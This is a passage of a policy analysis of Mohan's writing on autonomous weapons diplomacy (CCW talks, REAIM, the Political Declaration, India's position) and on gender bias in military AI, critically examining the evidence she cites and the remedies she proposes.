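Mohan also argued for a "life-cycle approach", in which legal and ethical checks begin at the design stage and continue through deployment until an army retires the weapon. This matters for software because, after a lawyer has approved a drone, an update may change which trucks it attacks. The GGE accepted the life-cycle idea for reducing risk but could not agree on legal reviews after modification, where the idea would make the most practical difference.

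Mohan saw a way forward in broader participation, national AI strategies and confidence-building measures, which make a state's conduct easier for others to understand, such as telling them how it tests weapons or whom it holds responsible. She also cited the call for a binding treaty by 2026 that the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross issued jointly in 2023. Delegates were still repeating that call in New York two years later, according to the *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. When Mohan spoke, about sixteen months remained and negotiations had not begun, and states will now miss the date.

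In 2023 she proposed moving the talks to another forum. Her 2025 notes do not repeat this proposal and give more space to measures that governments can take without a treaty. The notes are short, she was by then working for a UN institute, and the GGE had a draft that it lacked in 2023, so she may have thought leaving the GGE was a worse idea than before, or she may simply have left the proposal out. In both texts she wants to bring in people from outside government.

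In September 2026 the United States proposed a confidence-building measure in which governments would voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, and India asked for something similar. Such exchanges could prepare for a treaty by showing which practices states already share, or they could take up two years of meetings and replace a treaty. Mohan, who mentioned confidence-building measures alongside the call for binding law, seems to have meant them as preparation.

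### Pledges without legal force

Outside the UN, governments tried to agree on conduct without making law. At the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a Call to Action. In this general text on the responsible use of military AI, they invited governments to write national strategies. The summit in Seoul in September 2024 produced a fuller Blueprint for Action, which 61 states endorsed but China did not. The endorsing states agreed on the need for risk assessments, appropriate human involvement, and human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

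The Political Declaration is closer to a set of instructions for a defence ministry. The United States presented it in The Hague and revised it that November, and 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024. They undertake to review the legality of military AI, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to train staff to recognise a system's limits and avoid relying on it blindly. They should use methods that specialists can audit, test systems throughout their lives, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Several of these measures resemble the training and oversight Mohan called for in her 2022 brief. An early version also committed nuclear powers to human control over nuclear weapons, but the revised text omits this commitment.

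REAIM is broader in scope and includes companies and researchers in its meetings, whereas the Declaration is for governments only and sets them more specific tasks. Neither bans any weapon or provides for inspections or penalties. Governments assess their own performance, so a signature mainly shows what a government is willing to say in public.

By that measure, support has fallen. In A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed principles on human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. The United States and China were not among them. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but fear binding themselves while rivals do not. Delegates also blamed strained relations between the United States and its European allies. Some governments may have needed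 more time, so the drop from 61 to 35 may exaggerate the decline in support.

The United States and China both refused the principles in A Coruña, even though these had no legal force. This weakens one argument for non-binding pledges, that the strongest military powers will accept them because they demand so little. Carnegie lists the Political Declaration as reading for Mohan's interview, but its notes don't include her opinion of it.

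### India's preference for the CCW

India endorsed neither the documents from The Hague and Seoul nor the Political Declaration. In the General Assembly, it was one of four states to vote against the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons. It did not vote against the 2024 resolution, which only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed.

At the preparatory meeting of September 2026, India's ambassador said the CCW is the right forum because the major military powers sit there with everyone else, and that India wants no parallel mandates or competing sets of rules. India called the GGE's elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation" and asked the review conference to endorse them. It wanted the group to have enough time to keep deliberating, and to become a place where states compare how they apply the elements and the 11 Guiding Principles at home. The ambassador also said that states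 live in "different security realities" and that future rules should not hinder legitimate research or stigmatise the technology.

That last phrase is probably the most important. India has disputed borders with China and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed. A treaty outside the CCW might bind India without binding China, and an Indian general would see little merit in that. The same reasoning could explain why India keeps its distance from the voluntary pledges, although the ambassador was speaking only about autonomous weapons. India has preferred to write its own standards. In October 2024 its defence ministry launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, covering reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy.

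India's case has a weakness, because its ambassador wanted rules to keep pace with a fast-moving technology but also wanted more time for deliberation, in a forum that had taken nearly a decade to describe the weapons. Pakistan, which has long called for a ban, said at the November conference that the meeting's decision would make or break the convention's credibility.

Mohan's argument conflicts with India's policy, since she wanted the talks to leave the CCW and India objects to any second track. "Catch (20)22" does not mention India, either as the GGE's first chair or as one of the states that opposed most of the group's draft report in 2021. Carnegie's notes on the 2025 interview record no judgement of hers on Indian policy. These two texts are therefore not grounds for calling her a critic or an advocate of New Delhi. India has for decades stayed out of the treaties she offers as models,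 and if supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty now leave the CCW, India will most likely stay out of their treaty too.

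## Gender bias in military AI, 2023 to 2026

Mohan's writing on gender and military AI builds on Chandler's 2021 report for UNIDIR. Chandler reviewed about ten years of research on gender and machine learning, most of it civilian, and asked what it implied for armed forces. She uses "gender bias" to mean the privileging of one gender over others, which in an AI system appears as systematically different errors or treatment. Statisticians use "bias" more narrowly, for a systematic difference between a sample and the population. If nearly all the fighters in a region are men, a set of training pictures that reflects this exactly has no statistical bias, but a model may still learn from it that any man is probably a fighter.

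Chandler found plenty of evidence of bias in civilian AI but much less research on military systems. Her most telling military source is Nand Mulchandani, then chief technology officer of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who said in 2020 that the data behind current systems did not represent the world's terrain, or "even things like faces".

### Gaps in technology, law and policy

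In *Filling the Blanks*, published in August 2023, Mohan listed gaps in how military AI deals with gender and suggested remedies. The technological gap has three parts: data, models and people. Data sets may leave women out or misrepresent them, partly because few governments pay for better ones. Mohan cites a UN Women estimate that only 13 per cent of countries have a budget for gender statistics. A model can then spread a bias it has learned. If annotators keep labelling nurses as women and doctors as men, the model will do the same with new pictures. The people who label, test and operate a system may also add their own assumptions or overlook those already in it.

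Mohan treats data and models as the direct causes of bias, and people as the catalyst that allows it. That division is hard to maintain, since people also choose the data and design the model. *Gender bias and military applications of AI* (Bode, 2024) instead divides the problem into three stages: data, design and development, and use. This scheme is probably more practical for an army, because a different office is usually responsible for each stage.

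The legal gap is that no country was known to consider gender when it reviewed new weapons. The normative gap, as Mohan describes it, is that diplomats avoid the subject in the weapons talks and few of the roughly 70 national AI strategies deal with ethical questions such as bias. She traces these problems to male dominance in software and the military. She reports that 92 per cent of software professionals are men, and that women make up between 0.3 and 20 per cent of the armed forces in most countries. The software figure probably overstates the imbalance among people who build AI. A Stanford Social Innovation Review article that she cites elsewhere in the brief puts women at 22 per cent of professionals in AI and data science.

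### Women missed and men mistaken for fighters

Mohan fears two harms in particular. The first is that software fails to recognise a woman as human. In 2022 she had already described how a weapon programmed never to attack people could misidentify a woman as an object, so that its rules permit an attack, and injure or kill her. She thought the danger was greatest for women whose race the software also recognises poorly.

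Developers could miss such a fault if they looked only at the overall score. In a hypothetical test on 900 men and 100 women, the software correctly recognises 99 per cent of the men and 80 per cent of the women as people. It misses 9 men and 20 women, but its overall score is 97.1 per cent. At the same rates, it would recognise 89.5 per cent of people in a town where half are women.

However, a weapon that fails to recognize a woman would attack her only if it also mistook her for a target. A drone looking for ammunition trucks, for example, would have to take her for a truck. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in August 2025, describes a likelier course of events, involving software that estimates how many civilians are near a target. If the training pictures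 included nobody in a wheelchair, the software may not count people in wheelchairs. The commander then underestimates the harm and may approve a strike that the proportionality rule forbids. Software could also fail to count women, who could then be harmed without being mistaken for a target.

The second harm Mohan describes is software treating civilian men as combatants. She thinks an army might do this deliberately, by using facial recognition to pick out men and boys on the assumption that men fight and women do not. Better data would not help, because that assumption would be wrong even if the software distinguished men from women perfectly. People also applied it long before AI could. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) cite research on drone strikes in which forces assumed that men of a certain age in a certain place were lawful targets.

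A rule that doesn't mention sex can still affect mostly men. Just Security gives the example of software that treats digging beside a road at night as a sign that someone is planting a bomb. In some countries road crews work at night because it is cooler, and where those crews are male, nearly all the people wrongly flagged will be men. SIPRI's experts discussed similar indicators, such as prepaid phones and groups of armed men, who may be hunting or celebrating.

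SIPRI limits its definition of bias to unintentional unfairness, so it excludes an army's deliberate decision to treat men as fighters. Mohan's definition includes such decisions and is better for this purpose, because a deliberate rule puts civilians in no less danger than an unintentional one.

### What the civilian studies measured

Mohan reports that 44 per cent of 133 AI systems showed gender bias, and 26 per cent showed both gender and racial bias. These figures come from the Stanford Social Innovation Review article by Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi of the University of California, Berkeley. Smith and Rustagi collected publicly reported cases of bias since 1988 and found that 59 involved gender. Because the collection included only systems already found to be biased, the 44 per cent figure is the share of known bias cases that involve gender and does not measure how common bias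 is among AI systems.

Mohan's description of the 133 AI systems changed over time. In 2022 she wrote of "publicly available instances of bias in 133 AI systems", and in 2023 of "133 biased AI systems", though she wrongly attributed the study to Stanford. A careful reader of either version can tell that the study covered only biased systems. *Gender and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a factsheet by Mohan and her colleague Dongyoun Cho that UNIDIR published in August 2024, refers only to "133 AI systems employed across sectors". A diplomat who reads the factsheet will reasonably conclude that nearly half of all AI discriminates by gender.

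Her other main source is Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs' highest error rates were 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men and about 35 per cent for darker-skinned women.

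Mohan wrote in 2023 that most such software does "not recognise" darker female faces up to 34 per cent of the time, and the factsheet says that facial recognition does not "detect" certain faces. But the programs in the study were classifying gender, so an error meant calling a woman a man, which does not show that the software overlooked a person. The study is therefore weak support for Mohan's first harm. It is also relevant to her second, because if an army treats men as likely fighters, software that mistakes a woman for a man exposes her to the same danger they face.

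The figures are also old. Chandler reports a 2021 evaluation with lower error rates, although every classifier tested still did better on men, and error rates still tended to be higher for darker-skinned women. Tests of software that detects people are more relevant to the harm Mohan describes. In 2023, researchers from King's College London and other universities tested eight pedestrian detectors of the kind that self-driving cars need. Detection rates for men and women differed by only about one percentage point, but the detectors missed children more often than adults by about 20 percentage points. If military software has similar faults, children may be in more danger from the first harm than women are.

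In her interview with Outlook, Mohan used only civilian examples, including an app that sexualised women's portraits. She also said that Apple's credit card algorithm "was revealed to be sexist". She makes the same claim in *Filling the Blanks*, citing a 2019 news report that the authorities were investigating complaints. New York's financial regulator finished that investigation in 2021 and found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the lack of transparency.

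The main objection to Mohan's argument is that almost none of this evidence comes from a military system. A drone records people from above, often at a distance or in infrared, so its errors may not resemble those of software that examines portraits. SIPRI's report does not fill this gap, because it draws on existing literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical weapons. Mohan and Cho acknowledge the problem in their factsheet, writing that less research exists on military AI and that biases "may" lead to misidentification. Gaur's UN News interview with Mohan has a bolder headline, *‘Gender bias in AI’ impacts technology use on the battlefield*.

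The objection is a good reason to doubt any figure for how often the harms occur, but it hardly justifies assuming that they never do, because armed forces hold the test results and publish hardly any. An army that believes its software treats men and women alike could settle the matter by releasing the software's error rates for each. It might also show that soldiers make the same mistakes more often than the software does, which outsiders cannot currently judge.

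### The word "gender" in the weapons talks

According to Mohan and Cho, the GGE first discussed gender as a matter of participation. In 2017 and 2018, delegates spoke of including gender perspectives and having gender-balanced delegations. From 2019, they also discussed bias in data sets and algorithms.

By September 2021 a draft text referred to "social biases, including gender and racial bias", and Global Observatory's *AI is Often Biased* (2021) listed the phrase as a point of contention, welcomed by some states and opposed by others. Mohan writes that many countries asked to delete "gender biases" and keep the more politically neutral "social biases". She adds that the report of the 2021 session does mention data sets that can amplify gender or racial bias. But the group failed to agree on substance that year, so the mention may not show that everyone accepted the wording. Bias remained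 on the agenda in 2022 and 2023 but was missing from the final documents of both years.

The working paper *Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons* raised the subject again in March 2024. Bode (2024) called the debate around it the group's most substantive discussion of bias to date in *Falling under the radar*, and named six of the paper's sponsors, including Canada, Germany and Mexico. SIPRI later listed nine sponsors and UNIDIR counted ten, probably because other states joined. Mohan spoke at a UNIDIR side event during the same session.

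Delegates then argued over whether bias is always unwanted, since an army wants a weapon that is biased towards enemy tanks. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the United States, South Korea and Austria all spoke on the question. By September 2024 the chair's rolling text referred to "unwanted bias in data sets", as Colijn and Podar noted in *The issue of bias* (2024), written for the youth campaign Encode Justice. In August 2025 SIPRI still wrote that the CCW's outcome documents did not reflect the issue. It cited Mohan and Cho's year-old factsheet, so the statement shows that people were using Mohan's work but does not independently confirm the factsheet's claim.

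The wording would affect what a state has to do. "Social bias" can cover age and disability as well as gender, which is useful given the results for children. But a state could promise to reduce social bias without reporting results for women and men separately. "Unwanted" and "unintended" are weaker still, because they would not cover an army that deliberately treats men as fighters. The states now due to draft an instrument by consensus will have to choose the wording again, and any one of them can block the word "gender".

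### Whether the remedies would reduce errors

Mohan's *Fixing Gender Glitches in Military AI* (March 2024) divides its remedies into substantive ones, such as better data, and participatory ones, such as hiring and promoting more women. The two kinds differ considerably in how directly they could reduce errors.

Disaggregated data, meaning results recorded separately for each gender, would have exposed the fault in the invented test, but only with enough women in the sample. With 10 women instead of 100, a single mistake would change their error rate by ten percentage points. Adding pictures of women to the training data should also reduce the number of women the software misses. Mohan does not discuss a drawback of armies collecting such pictures. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, warn that data which represents a local population better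 may require more surveillance of that population. A woman in occupied territory may reasonably not want the army to have her picture.

Audits have the best supporting evidence. Later in 2018 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji retested the three companies from Gender Shades. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen from 21–35 per cent to 2–17 per cent. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first study, had rates of 31 and 22 per cent. Publicity probably caused much of the improvement, and auditors could test the products because the companies sold them openly. A targeting system has no such publicity and is not sold openly. Some of SIPRI's experts also doubted that anyone can sufficiently audit a black box. But comparing error rates for men and women requires only the system's outputs, and the explainability tools that Mohan recommends could then help to find the cause of any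 difference.

The Article 36 review is the obvious place for such a test of weapons. Mohan takes up a civil-society proposal to carry out the review as usual, then break down its results by gender and bring in gender advisers. This could prevent errors, since a reviewer can reject a weapon before anyone uses it. SIPRI similarly suggests that reviews test for discriminatory outputs across demographic groups. Mohan knew of no country that did so in 2023, so there is no record of results to judge.

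Reviewers would also need to know how large a gap is too large. International humanitarian law prohibits "adverse distinction", or discrimination by sex, race and similar criteria, but SIPRI finds it unclear whether this applies to targeting or only to people under a party's control, such as prisoners. The duty of precaution provides a stronger legal basis for judging a gap. If a test has shown that software misses one woman in five, a commander who relies on it alone to count civilians can hardly claim to have taken every feasible step to protect civilians.

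The case for training is weaker. Gender-sensitisation courses might lead annotators to question labels or analysts to check recommendations, but Mohan cites no measurement of either effect. SIPRI leaves open whether looking for bias would overburden soldiers in fast operations. Once a drone is flying without supervision, its operator cannot use that training to correct recognition errors.

SIPRI's experts put more weight on limiting where armies use these weapons, a measure missing from Mohan's lists. Most of them would keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and confine them to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would reduce both harms Mohan fears even if nobody found the bias in the software, because the software would have few civilians to misjudge. It is also the measure armies would find most burdensome.

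Bode argues that technical solutions are not enough, since bias also comes from the work cultures in which people design AI. That supports Mohan's call for more women in technology and the armed forces. The Stanford Social Innovation Review cites a study in which demographically diverse groups were better at reducing algorithmic bias, although the study did not involve weapons. SIPRI also recommends diverse teams, but warns that adding new members is only for show if they cannot change anything.

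Women's representation in diplomacy has the most indirect link to errors. Women make up about a third of the diplomats at arms-control meetings, according to the factsheet. UNIDIR's *Advancing Gender Equality* reports that the institute launched its Women in AI Fellowship in March 2024 and selected 31 women diplomats for it. Equal representation is a fair aim in itself, and diplomats who understand error rates can ask for them. But diplomats speak on their governments' instructions, and the fellowship cannot change those instructions when a government wants the word "gender" removed.
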